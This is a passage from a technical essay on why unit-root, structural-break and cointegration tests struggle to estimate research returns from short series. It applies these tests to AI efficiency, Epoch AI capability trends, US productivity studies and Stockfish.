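y_t − y_(t−1) = a + bt + δ y_(t−1) + error

Here δ equals φ − 1. If the series returns to its trend, a value above trend tends to be followed by slower growth, so δ is negative. If it has a unit root, δ is zero. This is the null hypothesis, the assumption we keep unless the data contradict it. The test statistic is the t-statistic on δ, but the threshold is much stricter than usual because least squares tends to give a negative estimate of δ even for a true random walk. The 5 per cent threshold is about −3.4 in large samples and about −4 with ten observations.

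A short series rarely produces a statistic that extreme. By a rough calculation, ten observations with independent noise around a trend give a typical statistic of about −3, so the test would usually fail to reject a unit root. This is the easiest realistic case for the test, because every shock is gone within a year. With φ = 0.6, the typical statistic is about −2, close to what a true random walk gives.

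Econometricians have complained for decades that the Dickey-Fuller test has low power, meaning a low probability of rejecting a false null hypothesis. Gonzalo and Lee (1996) thought the complaint unfair. In their numerical comparisons, ordinary t-tests on the coefficients of stationary series had similar and often worse problems. If they are right, a better test would not help much, because persistence itself is hard to estimate.

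The KPSS test, which Kwiatkowski, Phillips, Schmidt and Shin introduced in 1992, reverses the null hypothesis and assumes that the series is trend-stationary. The researcher detrends the series and keeps a running total of the residuals, which stays small if the residuals are independent but drifts far from zero if they wander. The statistic is the sum of the squared running totals, divided by n² and by an estimate of the residual variance. Values above 0.146 reject trend-stationarity at the 5 per cent level.

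With ten observations and independent noise, the KPSS statistic averages 0.08. For a ten-year random walk, it exceeds 0.146 only about 40 per cent of the time, again by a rough calculation. That percentage is for the simplest version of the test, which assumes independent noise and rejects stationarity too often when the noise is persistent but still stationary. Allowing for persistence requires the same kind of variance estimate as the Newey-West correction, with the same weakness in short series.

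The problem remains in longer series. *Testing for unit roots based on sample autocovariances* (2020) compares several tests in simulations with 40, 70 and 100 observations, at least four times as many as in a decade of annual data. The KPSS test had impressive power, but partly because it tends to reject stationarity too often when the series is stationary.

Researchers sometimes run both tests in the hope that they agree. If Dickey-Fuller rejects and KPSS does not, the series is probably trend-stationary, and the opposite result suggests a unit root. But with ten observations, the most likely outcome is that neither test rejects, whether the series is a random walk or a trend with independent noise. A researcher who runs only one test will then tend to accept its null hypothesis, so Dickey-Fuller will appear to support differencing and KPSS will appear to support detrending.

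### Why monthly data add little

Collecting data monthly instead of yearly turns ten years into 120 observations, but it may improve these tests less than the larger sample suggests. In *Testing the random walk hypothesis* (1985), Shiller and Perron calculated the power of random-walk tests for samples that covered a fixed period at different frequencies. Over a wide range of cases, power depended more on how many years the data covered than on the number of observations. For one simple test, based on runs of rises and falls, adding observations beyond a certain point made power fall rapidly.

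A test can detect that shocks fade only if the series covers enough time for them to do so. With a yearly φ of 0.6, half of a shock is gone after 1.4 years. Ten years contain about seven such periods, whether the readings are yearly or weekly.

The effective sample size for an average shows the same thing. Ten annual observations with φ = 0.6 are equivalent to 2.5 independent ones. The matching monthly φ is the twelfth root of 0.6, or 0.958, so using 120 monthly observations raises the effective sample size only to 120 × 0.042/1.958, or just under 2.6. For the average growth of a random walk, monthly data add nothing, because the best estimate is the last value minus the first, divided by the number of years.

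Averaging twelve monthly readings cuts measurement error by a factor of about 3.5 if the errors are independent from month to month, and the differencing example shows how valuable that can be. But most errors in AI series last much longer than a month, and many of the monthly values would be interpolated.

### When a change of trend looks like a unit root

Both tests assume one straight trend. *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis* (Perron, 1989) showed that if the trend changes once, standard tests cannot reject a unit root even in an infinitely long series. A straight line fitted through a bend leaves long runs of residuals on one side of the line, which resemble the effects of shocks that never fade.

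An extreme case makes this easy to check. Suppose that log A rises along a perfectly straight line for five years and along a steeper one for the next five, without any noise. The residuals from a single line through all ten points are proportional to

2, 1, 0, −1, −2, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2

Their Durbin-Watson statistic is 8/20, or 0.4, which suggests severe serial correlation. The KPSS statistic is 0.26, so the test rejects stationarity. The Dickey-Fuller statistic is about −0.4, far from −4, so the test does not reject a unit root. This time the two tests agree, but both are wrong because the series contains no random shocks.

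The change can also be in the level. Perron applied tests that allow for a break to 14 long US economic series, in which Charles Nelson and Charles Plosser had earlier found mostly unit roots. He allowed for a sudden drop in level at the crash of 1929 and rejected a unit root in 11 of the 14. For quarterly US output after the Second World War, he allowed for slower growth after the 1973 oil shock and again rejected a unit root. On this view, the effects of economic shocks fade, except for those two.

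Perron's conclusion depends on treating the two events as outside the process that generates ordinary shocks. Zivot and Andrews, in *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock*, objected that he treated the break dates as known in advance, although nobody would have picked 1929 without having seen what happened. Searching for the date that makes a series look most trend-stationary raises the chance of a false rejection, so the test needs a stricter threshold. That further reduces power, which is already low with ten observations.

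Breaks also undermine the time-trend control. Wu and colleagues regressed a random walk on an unrelated series whose trend had a break, and included a straight time trend. With no persistence in the explanatory series, the false-finding rate was 9 per cent with 50 observations, 33 per cent with 100 and 100 per cent with 10,000. Correcting for serial correlation and adding any break in the dependent variable brought the rate back to around 5 per cent, but they assumed that the number and dates of the breaks were known. With ten AI observations, such a regression would have to estimate five unknowns (a constant, a trend, a change in the trend, the effect of research input and φ) as well as the date of the break.

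More flexible tests allow the trend to change gradually instead of breaking on a single date. *Unit Root Testing with Slowly Varying Trends* (2020) proposes tests that pool results from shorter blocks of the data. When the trend has no break, these tests are about as powerful as the standard ones if the blocks are long, but less powerful if they are short. The same rule for block length would split a ten-year series into six-year blocks, and six years is too short to detect persistence within a block.

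### The acceleration of 2024

AI data may well contain a break of this kind. The best-documented change of pace in the field is a break in Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, and it falls inside the decade that anyone estimating r would use. The index measures capability, which depends on training compute as well as algorithms, so this break does not by itself show a break in algorithmic efficiency.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* covers the 17 models that set a record on the index between December 2021 and December 2025. Epoch tried 5,000 break dates and found the best fit at April 2024, the same month that Ho, Denain and colleagues found, with the slope rising from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The bent line scored better than a straight one on both AIC and BIC, two standard measures of fit that penalise extra parameters, and the AIC evidence ratio was 13.5 to 1.

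This is less decisive than it sounds. The reported scores imply that the straight line accounts for about 94 per cent of the variation and that the bend raises this to 96.5. The scores are also calculated as if the 17 errors were independent, though errors in a series of record-holders tend to persist. If neighbouring errors had a correlation of only a third, the effective sample size would be about half of 17. Halving the improvement in fit, as a crude adjustment, would leave the bent line almost no advantage after the penalty. The bootstrap interval for the break runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and Epoch AI did not compare the bend with a smooth acceleration. Ho, Denain and colleagues suggest, in discussing future work, that real accelerations may be more continuous than a single break.

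Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) later provided stronger evidence. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and judged each curve by how well it predicted models released after the data it was fitted to. This is a tougher standard, because a curve that merely follows a run of persistent errors will tend to predict badly once the run ends. Three measures showed an acceleration: the index itself, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics score. Two separate lines described those three best, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast as the others.

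A single straight line best fitted the fourth measure, a coding benchmark called WeirdML. Epoch AI notes that WeirdML covers only about a year before reasoning models, too little to detect a break reliably. The three positive results are not fully independent, because the measures behind them score many of the same models on mathematics and programming, which laboratories have deliberately trained for. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, objects that the index and the time horizon may both have accelerated in 2024 because of a shared measurement artefact. The tests that predict later models cannot rule this out, since a persistent artefact is as predictable as real progress.

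With data up to September 2026, Epoch AI puts the trend at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning ones, based on 13 and 10 record-setting models. In September 2024, where the two lines overlap in time, the reasoning line is already 4.7 points higher, or about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate. The break therefore includes both a jump in level and a change in slope, the two kinds of break that Perron studied. The newer data make it much less likely that the break was only a temporary run of lucky releases. The growth rate remains uncertain, however, because several accelerating curves predicted about equally well in the April report, and the newer data do not show which is right.

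For estimates of r, the harder problem is how to handle the break once one accepts it. Perron could plausibly treat the 1929 crash as an outside event, but reasoning models came from research. A regression of efficiency on research input that adds a separate term for the 2024 break would therefore attribute to the break gains that researchers produced, and could hide the effect it is meant to measure. Without the term, if research input also happened to accelerate around 2024, for instance because investment surged, the regression would attribute the whole gain to the extra input, when a single good idea might have produced most of it without any increase in effort.

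## Cointegration between research input and efficiency

Cointegration methods estimate the long-run relation between the levels of two series, which differencing discards. Two series with unit roots are cointegrated if some linear combination of them is stationary, meaning that each series can drift without limit while the combination keeps returning to a stable mean. Robert Engle and Clive Granger set out the theory in 1987, and economists have since applied it to research and productivity. It suits the study of AI progress because the Jones law predicts such a relation between research input and efficiency, with r as its slope.

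### What the Jones law predicts

In logarithms, the Jones law is

log g_A = log θ + λ log I − β log A

If efficiency growth is stationary, the left-hand side is stationary, so λ log I − β log A must be too, even though shocks to log I and log A are permanent. Dividing this combination by −β gives log A − r log I. If research input rises permanently by 10 per cent and r is 1.29, this difference drops by 0.12 at first, then returns to its old average as efficiency rises.

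The argument holds only if λ and β are both above zero. If efficiency grows at a constant rate for reasons unrelated to research, both are zero, and nothing keeps log A and log I from drifting apart. Steady growth in efficiency is therefore not, by itself, evidence of cointegration.

### How quickly gaps close

The Jones law also predicts how fast efficiency returns to the long-run relation. Let z be the gap between log A and the long-run level for the current amount of research input. When z is zero, efficiency grows at its steady rate, r g_I. When efficiency is ahead of that level, ideas are harder to find than usual and growth is slower:

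g_A = r g_I e^(−βz)

The gap changes at a rate equal to actual efficiency growth minus steady growth. For small gaps, e^(−βz) is about 1 − βz, so

change in z per year = r g_I (e^(−βz) − 1) ≈ −β r g_I z = −λ g_I z

The gap therefore shrinks at the rate λ g_I and halves every 0.69/(λ g_I) years, as does the gap in growth rates. The equation for the path of productivity growth in Ha and Howitt (2006), *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D*, gives the same rate when gaps are small. On a steady path λ g_I equals β g_A, so the half-life of a gap is the doubling time of efficiency divided by β.

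| Field | Values used | Decay rate per year | Half-life | Length of record | Half-lives in the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | β = 1, g_A = 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.6 years | 10 years | 16 |
| Stockfish | λ = 0.39, g_I = 0.23 | 0.09 | 8 years | 11 years | 1.4 |
| US productivity | β = 3.1, g_A = 0.014 | 0.044 | 16 years | 66 years | 4 |

By this measure, ten years of AI data could be more informative than 66 years of US productivity data. AI efficiency doubles in months, so if the Jones law holds, ten years is many times longer than a shock takes to fade. US productivity takes about half a century to double, so shocks to it fade slowly even with a much higher β.

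All three half-lives are uncertain. The β of 1 for AI is an assumption. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues estimated a range of 0.22 to 4.1 for β, which puts the half-life between 0.2 and 3.3 years. The β of 3.1 for the United States comes from Bloom and his co-authors, who assumed that λ is 1. Erdil and colleagues' own estimate of 5.4 would cut the half-life to nine years. The Stockfish half-life is also rough because the program's efficiency grew nearly three times as fast as its steady rate, which suggests a large shortfall, and large shortfalls close faster than the approximation implies.

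A regression can include this return to the long-run relation directly. In error-correction form, the equation for efficiency is

change in log A = a + α × (last year's gap) + c × (change in log I) + error

The coefficient α is negative if efficiency falls back after rising above the long-run level implied by research input. The decay rates above imply an α of about −0.67 for AI, −0.09 for Stockfish and −0.04 for US productivity. For example, if AI efficiency were 0.5 log units above its long-run level, the gap would be about 0.17 after one year and 0.06 after two.

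Engle and Granger showed that if two series are cointegrated, at least one of them must respond to deviations from their long-run relationship. Research input may be the only one that does, for example if investors increase funding for AI laboratories after a run of breakthroughs. The two series would then be cointegrated because progress attracts research, and the slope would not measure returns to research.

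### Why the slope converges quickly

With independent observations, the error in an estimated slope shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so quadrupling the data halves it. The error shrinks faster in a regression between cointegrated random walks, a property econometricians call superconsistency. Quadrupling the data then cuts the error to about a quarter if the series have no drift, and to about an eighth if they have drift.

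This happens because the explanatory variable keeps moving further from where it started while the gap stays about the same size, so the regression measures the slope of a line over an ever longer distance with the same amount of noise. In a long enough series, even influences that would bias an ordinary regression, such as progress attracting research funding, have a negligible effect on the estimated slope.

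These results hold in large samples. In a short series, a gap that grows or shrinks over the period distorts the estimated slope, which is one reason the ratio of growth rates was so misleading for Stockfish. The ordinary standard error is also unreliable, because the gap is usually serially correlated and related to changes in research input. A standard remedy, which James Stock and Mark Watson published in 1993, adds to the regression the changes in input from the year before, the same year and the year after. With ten annual observations, that leaves seven data points to estimate five coefficients.

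### Fixed trends can look the same

Fast convergence is no evidence that the relation is real. Suppose that log A and log I follow separate fixed trends with independent noise, as in the ten-observation example where research has no effect. Multiplying log I by g_A/g_I gives it the same trend as log A, so subtracting it from log A cancels the trend and leaves only noise:

log A − (g_A/g_I) log I = constant + e − (g_A/g_I) u

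This combination is stationary, and the estimated slope converges on g_A/g_I just as fast as a true cointegrating slope would. By definition the two series are not cointegrated, because neither has a unit root, but ten observations are too few to tell whether a series has one.

If log A and log I are unrelated random walks with drift, the same subtraction cancels the drifts but not the accumulated shocks, so the combination wanders. Cointegration requires the accumulated shocks to cancel too. The wandering is hard to see over ten years. With yearly shocks of 0.5 in log A and 0.2 in log I, the combination typically wanders by about 1.8 log units while log A rises by 11, so the two series would appear to move together closely on a chart.

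One safeguard is to add a time trend to the regression of log A on log I, but this reduces precision as much as detrending does.

### Testing for cointegration

In the Engle-Granger procedure, the researcher first checks that both series have unit roots, then regresses log A on log I, and finally runs a Dickey-Fuller test on the residuals. The null hypothesis is that the residuals have a unit root, which would mean no cointegration. The threshold is stricter than for a single series because the least-squares fit makes the residuals as small as possible, so they look more stationary than they are.

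The economist James MacKinnon estimated the thresholds by simulation and published formulas that adjust them for sample size. His simulations started at roughly 20 observations, so applying the formulas to ten observations is an extrapolation.

The bounds test, which Pesaran, Shin and Smith published in 2001, doesn't require knowing in advance whether the explanatory variable has a unit root. The researcher regresses the change in log A on last year's log A, last year's log I and the current change in log I, then uses an F test to check whether both lagged levels can be left out. The test has a lower threshold, which is correct if the explanatory variable is stationary, and an upper one, which is correct if it has a unit root. A statistic above the upper threshold is evidence of a long-run relation, one below the lower threshold is not, and one in between is inconclusive.

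The test is useful when it is unclear whether research input has a unit root, but it doesn't rule out that the two series follow unrelated fixed trends unless the regression includes a time trend. It also assumes that research input does not respond to the gap, which is doubtful if funding follows success.

Pesaran, Shin and Smith calculated their thresholds for very large samples. Paresh Narayan's 2005 thresholds, for 30 to 80 observations, are noticeably higher. With ten observations the regression has nine data points and four coefficients, which leaves five degrees of freedom. In an ordinary F test of two coefficients, the statistic would then have to reach 5.8 instead of the large-sample 3.0, so the bounds should probably be about twice their large-sample values.

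Søren Johansen's test treats all the series as a system, so the researcher does not have to choose which one depends on the other. Abdih and Joutz (2006) explain the method in detail in *Relating the Knowledge Production Function to Total Factor Productivity*. Each series' yearly change depends on last year's levels of all the series, and the coefficients on those levels form a matrix. The matrix's rank, or number of independent rows, equals the number of cointegrating relations. If the rank is zero, there are none, and the researcher should use changes rather than levels. Full rank means that the series were stationary to begin with. Two series are cointegrated when the rank is one.

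The test statistic depends on how strongly the yearly changes correlate with the best linear combination of last year's levels. In a short sample, some combination will correlate strongly by chance, so the test finds cointegration too often. A common correction multiplies the threshold by T/(T − pk), where T is the number of usable observations, p the number of series and k the number of lags. Cheung and Lai supported this correction with simulations in 1993.

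The table gives 5 per cent thresholds for two series. The entries for ten observations are extrapolations or rough scalings, because none of the published tables covers so small a sample.

| Test | Large sample | 30 observations | 10 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engle-Granger | −3.34 | −3.55 | about −4.0 |
| Engle-Granger with a time trend | −3.78 | −4.11 | about −4.9 |
| Bounds test, lower and upper | 4.94 and 5.73 | 5.40 and 6.35 | about 9.5 and 11 |
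| Johansen, one lag | 15.5 | 16.6 | about 20 |

With two lags, the Johansen threshold for ten observations would rise from about 20 to about 31, twice the standard large-sample value of 15.5. An analyst who used the standard value could easily find cointegration between unrelated series.

### What a decade of AI data could show

Ten observations would settle little, even with perfect measurements. By a rough calculation, the Engle-Granger statistic would typically be about −2.8 if the Jones law held with a half-life of 0.6 years, and about −2 if the two series were unrelated random walks. Neither is close to the threshold of −4. With twenty years of data, the statistic would typically be −3.6 if the law held, so the test would detect the relation about half the time.

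Series with unrelated fixed trends give stronger evidence of cointegration on this test than the true relation does. With independent noise, their test statistic is typically −3.5 with ten observations and −4.7 with twenty, because their residuals have no persistence. With twenty years of data, the test without a time trend would usually indicate cointegration between unrelated series.

Measurement error creates a similar problem. Suppose efficiency and research input are unrelated random walks with drift, with yearly shocks of 0.2 and 0.15, and analysts measure log A with an independent error of 0.5 each year. After fitting a line through ten observations, about four-fifths of the variation in the residuals would be measurement error. Each year's error does not carry over to the next, so the estimated α would be close to −1. Someone who believed the Jones law might mistake this for very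 fast adjustment, even though only the measurement error had reversed.

Independent quarterly readings could help distinguish a true gap from measurement error, even though more frequent data add little to a unit-root test. With a half-life of 0.6 years, a true gap would shrink by about 25% each quarter, whereas an independent error would be gone by the next reading. Annual data can barely distinguish the two because most of a true gap disappears within a year. But errors in AI data often last for several quarters, for example when laboratories keep using the same flawed benchmark, and such errors would also fade gradually.

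A decade of data could be more informative about AI than about productivity, but only if efficiency responds to research, analysts can measure efficiency precisely, and the data consist of separate annual readings. Most of the AI series are single average growth rates, which cannot show how efficiency deviates from its long-run relationship with research input.

### Studies of national research and productivity

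Economists have much longer series for countries, and they have mostly used them to choose between two theories of growth. Semi-endogenous theory is the Jones law with β above zero, so steady productivity growth requires research input to keep growing. In Schumpeterian theory, β is zero, but a growing economy spreads its research over more products, so steady growth requires only that research keep a constant share of the economy. The choice matters for estimates of r, which equals λ/β and has no finite value if β is zero.

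Abdih and Joutz applied the Johansen test to four US series for 1953–1997: domestic patent applications, the accumulated stock of patents, the number of scientists and engineers in research, and productivity. They found two cointegrating relations. In the first, a 1 per cent rise in the patent stock is associated with a 1.44 per cent rise in new patents, and a 1 per cent rise in researchers with a 0.21 per cent rise. The relation also includes a downward trend of 2.3 per cent a year. In terms of the Jones law, λ is 0.21 and β is 1 − 1.44, or −0.44, so past ideas make new ones easier to find.

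The second relation links productivity to the patent stock, but only weakly. The coefficient is 0.108 with a standard error of 0.141, and it is not significantly different from zero in a formal test. If it is zero, the relation only describes productivity returning to its own trend of 0.9 per cent a year, and productivity would be trend-stationary rather than cointegrated with another variable.

Abdih and Joutz also tested only productivity and the number of researchers for cointegration, and found none. This test is the closest equivalent to comparing log A with log I.

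The finding of two relations seems to hold up after the usual small-sample correction. The statistic for testing whether there is only one relation was 58.9. Correcting for 45 observations, four series and one lag is equivalent to lowering it to about 54, still well above the usual threshold of about 43. But the model also includes a time trend and three dummy variables (terms that switch on in particular years) for changes in patenting, which bring each equation to nine coefficients. With ten annual observations, each equation would have only nine data points after the lag, and the model would fit them perfectly whatever their values.

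The way the patent stock is built raises a more serious doubt. Each year's stock is 85 per cent of the previous year's stock plus the new patents, so if new patents grow at a steady rate, the stock must eventually grow at the same rate. This accounting link alone implies a coefficient of 1 between new patents and a stock built from them. When Abdih and Joutz replaced the total stock with the stock of domestic patents, they got a coefficient of 1 and took it as support for strong benefits from past ideas.

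The strongest adjustment in their model may have the same origin. When new patents exceed their long-run level, the stock grows faster in the following period, with a coefficient of 0.135 and a standard error of 0.008. The accounting rule implies a coefficient of about 0.17 for patents of all kinds, even if old ideas have no effect on new ones.

The unit-root tests behind the model are also a problem. The Johansen test assumes that the yearly changes in each series are stationary. Abdih and Joutz concluded that the changes in the patent stock are stationary once they allow for a break in 1985. But the null hypothesis of Perron's test is a unit root, and their statistic of −2.1 is far from the −3.8 needed to reject it.

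Ha and Howitt tested semi-endogenous and Schumpeterian growth theory on US data from the early 1950s to 2000. They found no cointegration between the logarithms of productivity and research input, which counts against semi-endogenous theory. They did find cointegration between the logarithms of GDP and research spending, with a coefficient of 1, as Schumpeterian theory predicts. The share of GDP spent on research stayed between 2.1 and 2.9 per cent from 1957 to 2000. *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D* (Ha and Howitt, 2007), the published version, reaches the same conclusion and adds that productivity growth was stationary although the growth of research input had fallen to about a third of its earlier rate.

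Madsen (2008) and Saunoris (2011) also found more support for Schumpeterian than for semi-endogenous growth theory. Madsen, in *Semi-Endogenous Versus Schumpeterian Growth Models*, tested the theories on international data. Saunoris, in *An empirical note on R & D growth models with regional implications*, re-examined them with US data for 1960–2007.

Two more recent papers favour semi-endogenous theory instead. Peter Kruse-Andersen's *Testing R&D-Based Endogenous Growth Models* (2017) estimated a cointegrated system of US productivity, research intensity and employment for 1953–2014. Herzer's *Semi-endogenous versus Schumpeterian growth models* (2020) used US data and a panel of 19 other OECD countries for 1980–2014.

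| Study | Data | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdih and Joutz | United States, 1953–1997 | Johansen test | Two relations among four series, none between productivity and researchers alone |
| Ha and Howitt | United States, early 1950s to 2000 | Cointegration tests and forecasts | Favours Schumpeterian theory |
| Madsen | International | Tests of the production of knowledge | Favours Schumpeterian theory |
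| Saunoris | United States, 1960–2007 | Re-examination of the two previous models | Favours Schumpeterian theory |
| Kruse-Andersen | United States, 1953–2014 | Cointegrated system of three series | Favours semi-endogenous theory |
| Herzer | United States and 19 other OECD countries, 1980–2014 | Unit-root and cointegration tests | Favours semi-endogenous theory |

### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement is about how to measure ideas. Abdih and Joutz used patents and estimated β at zero or less, while estimates from US productivity are between 3 and 5. Abdih and Joutz think knowledge grew quickly but spread slowly into the economy. Herzer considers measuring knowledge by patents a conceptual flaw in many of the 17 studies he reviews, and he uses productivity instead.

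Herzer also objects to how earlier studies handled their data. Some interpolated missing research figures or adjusted spending with a general price index. Some used yearly changes of cointegrated variables without an error-correction term, which omits the adjustment toward the long-run relation. Others used too few lags in their unit-root tests, which can make the research share of GDP look stationary when it is not. This matters because a stationary research share is the main prediction that separates Schumpeterian from semi-endogenous theory in such tests.

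A stationary share would be weak evidence for Schumpeterian theory. Herzer points out that semi-endogenous theory also implies a constant share once the economy reaches its steady path. A constant share is compatible with the no-effect baseline too. If firms and governments devote about 2.5 per cent of GDP to research every year, research spending and GDP will be cointegrated with a coefficient of 1, whether or not the research raises productivity.

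The failure to find cointegration between productivity and research is not decisive either, because the tests had almost no chance of finding it. With a half-life of 16 years, 45 years of data contain fewer than three half-lives. By a rough calculation, a 5 per cent Engle-Granger test would detect a true relation barely more often than it would falsely report one, and it would need about 300 years of annual data to have a 50 per cent chance of detection.

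Slow adjustment also weakens Ha and Howitt's other argument, that semi-endogenous theory kept predicting a slowdown that did not happen. At a decay rate of 0.044 a year, productivity growth lags research growth by an average of 23 years. Much of the effect of slower research growth would therefore have appeared after their data ended, which makes the theory hard to test with 50 years of data. Ha and Howitt consider slow adjustment, and note that it becomes extreme as β approaches 0.

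The same arithmetic makes the findings that support semi-endogenous theory less convincing. Herzer's 35 years of data cover about two half-lives of adjustment for a single country. His panel has more data, but 19 countries that share technologies and recessions provide much less information than 19 independent ones. If a test finds cointegration in such a short record, either adjustment is much faster than the US estimates suggest or shared trends partly explain the result.

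*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) models how deep learning might speed up research, using illustrative values chosen after a survey of earlier studies. The survey includes the 0.21 and 1.44 from Abdih and Joutz, which it labels as international although the data are American, but omits the downward trend of 2.3 per cent a year that they estimated with those figures. Without that trend, the two coefficients would imply that US patent applications grew by about 3.6 per cent a year, when they grew by 1.7. Besiroglu and colleagues chose 0.5 for the effect of existing ideas, which is within the range of the other studies. They could not have used 1.44 for this effect, because their model has a steady growth rate only if the value is below 1.

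## Testing research input against a no-effect baseline

A researcher can fit the Jones law to successive changes in efficiency, once with λ free and once with λ fixed at zero, so that research input has no effect, and compare how well the two versions predict those changes. Cointegration tests instead look for a long-run relation between the levels of the two series. Erdil and colleagues call rejecting λ = 0 "a basic threshold" that a measure of research input should pass before anyone relies on it for predictions. Stockfish's testing effort passed, but the number of US researchers did not. The machine-learning fields have too little data for the test.

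### A Jones law with random changes

The Jones law gives exactly one growth rate for each combination of A and I. To fit it to real data, Erdil and colleagues add chance. In the simplest version, over a short period of length Δt,

growth in A = m + noise, where m = θ A^(−β) I^λ Δt

and the variance of the noise is proportional to m. The idea is that research effort acts like a clock. If a laboratory raises its effective research, I^λ, fourfold, each month counts as four months at the old pace. Expected progress is then four times as large, but the noise is only twice as large, because it adds up four months of independent luck.

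For each pair of neighbouring readings, the model uses the earlier value of A and the research input since then to calculate a probability for every possible value of the later reading. The likelihood is the product of the probabilities of the values that occurred. The best-fitting λ, β and θ maximize this likelihood.

Statisticians compare likelihoods on a logarithmic scale, in units called nats. Suppose efficiency grew by 0.9 log units in some year. One model had predicted 1.0 and another 1.2, both with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.2. The observed growth is 2.7 times as probable under the first model, a lead of one nat.

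In this comparison, a trend shared by research input and efficiency does not count as evidence that input has an effect. Efficiency can still grow through θ when λ = 0, so including research input improves the fit only if efficiency grew faster than expected from its level when input was high.

The method assumes that, given the last reading and the input since then, the next change is independent of all earlier ones. Real progress may violate this assumption, because a good idea might make follow-up gains easier for two years, whatever the staffing. The model would then treat each fast month as separate evidence. Research input is persistent too, and this combination produced false findings in the stock-return regressions that Ferson and colleagues studied. Measurement errors break the assumption in the opposite direction, because an overestimate of A raises one change and lowers the next.

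Erdil and colleagues describe four versions of the model, with different forms of noise. In one, each unit of research has its own noise, and in another, all research done at the same moment shares the same noise. They say this choice substantially changes the estimates of λ, β and r in practice, but each case study gives results for only one version.

### US productivity

For the United States, Erdil and colleagues use data from Bloom and his co-authors, who estimated the number of researchers by dividing investment in intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. The table compares the US results with those for Stockfish. The rows for the gain from freeing λ and for the held-out data are in nats, and the gain is calculated from the p-value.

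| | US productivity | Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Data on efficiency | 66 yearly changes, 1948–2014 | 255 readings, 2013–2024 |
| λ (standard error) | 1.33 (0.82) | 0.392 (0.079) |
| β (standard error) | 5.42 (2.51) | 0.476 (0.066) |
| r (standard error) | 0.251 (0.056), if λ > 0 | 0.825 (0.15) |
| Ratio of growth rates | 0.27 | 2.4 |
| Gain from freeing λ | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| p-value for λ = 0 | 0.13 | 0.004 |
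| Gain on held-out data | – | 2.79 |

Freeing a parameter always improves the fit, by about half a nat on average if the parameter is useless. In a large sample, a gain above 1.9 nats would occur by chance only one time in twenty. The US gain of 1.1 nats is smaller than that. Erdil and colleagues note that 66 changes are too few for the large-sample theory to hold exactly, but they got a similar answer when they refit the model 100 times to artificially varied data. λ came out negative in six of those refits, for a p-value of about 0.06.

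Alexey Guzey and others had already criticized how Bloom and his co-authors chose their inputs, and Erdil and colleagues say this weak result strengthens that criticism.

The lack of a significant result strengthens that criticism only slightly, because the test had little chance of detecting an effect. With a standard error of about 0.85, a true λ of 1 would give a significant result only about one time in five. For an 80 per cent chance, λ would have to be about 2.4, meaning that doubling the number of researchers would make productivity grow about five times as fast, which hardly anyone believes. The result is about what one would expect whether research mattered a good deal or not at all.

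Erdil and colleagues also simulated productivity from their fitted model and found that the simulated histories look much like the real one. A model in which research input has no effect (λ = 0) can also produce slow, irregular growth, so the resemblance does not help show that research input has an effect either.

### Stockfish

The chess data are much better. Stockfish's developers measure its strength in Elo points, the rating scale used for chess players, by having versions of the program play each other. Erdil and colleagues convert these points into efficiency using a published relation between speed and strength, in which doubling computing speed adds about 99 points.

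The Stockfish record is larger than the US data and has much weaker collinearity, because it includes periods with similar efficiency but different amounts of testing. The standard error of λ is a tenth of the US one.

The chess data reject λ = 0 (p = 0.004). The estimate of r is well above zero, but its 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.1, so r could be above or below the threshold of 1.

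As a further check, Erdil and colleagues fitted both versions of the model to the first 80 per cent of the readings and compared how well they predicted the rest. The version with λ free did better by 2.79 nats, which means it made the held-out data about 16 times as probable. Erdil and colleagues call this advantage slight, and over some 51 readings it averages only about 5 or 6 per cent per reading.

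They chose the 80 per cent cut so that the fitting data would include the jump in 2020, when Stockfish adopted a neural network. Otherwise neither version would have been fitted to data containing such a jump, and the comparison would have depended on which one happened to allow for larger unexpected changes. The reason is sensible, but it means they chose the cut after seeing the data, and they report results for only one cut.

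The two measures of uncertainty for λ don't agree well. The estimate is five standard errors from zero, which would normally imply a p-value below one in a million, but its p-value is 0.004, which corresponds to 2.9 standard errors. The two need not match in a model that allows for large jumps, but the p-value of 0.004 is safer to use because it implies weaker evidence of an effect.

Even that figure assumes that the changes are independent. If the unexplained part of one change had a correlation φ of about 0.37 with the next, the variance factor (1 + φ)/(1 − φ) would be 2.2 and the p-value would rise to about 0.05. The readings are on average 16 days apart, and follow-up gains from a good idea could plausibly produce that much persistence between them. Errors in the Elo measurements would lower the correlation, so the net effect could go in either direction.

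Erdil and colleagues worry more about endogeneity, meaning that the input may respond to progress or to the prospect of it. Developers may run more tests when the program seems about to improve. Suppose they run twice as many tests in promising months, and efficiency grows 30 per cent faster in those months for reasons unrelated to the amount of testing. The fitted λ would then be ln 1.3/ln 2, or 0.38, almost exactly the published estimate, even if the extra tests achieved nothing.

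The bias could also be in the other direction if developers test more when progress is slow. The usual remedy is to find a variable that affects progress only by changing the amount of testing. Erdil and colleagues looked for one but found none that was convincing. They accept that further controls or a different model could overturn the result.

### Fields with a single growth figure

Erdil and colleagues treated two older fields, SAT solvers and linear programming, the same way as computer vision and reinforcement learning, updating a broad prior on a single average growth rate. SAT solvers are programs that work out whether a logical formula can be true. Linear programming finds the best plan under constraints such as limited materials or time.

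λ and β each have a prior median of 1 and a 90 per cent range from 0.08 to 12.7. So r also has a prior median of 1, but its range is from 0.027 to 37.5, with the upper end 1,400 times the lower. The table shows how much a single figure narrows this range.

| Field | Efficiency doublings in the record | r, median | r, 90% range | Upper end ÷ lower end | Ratio of growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
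| Computer vision | 13.3 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | 2.9 | 1.45 |
| SAT solvers | 10.5 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | 5.4 | 4.17 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.4 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | 8.0 | 1.66 |
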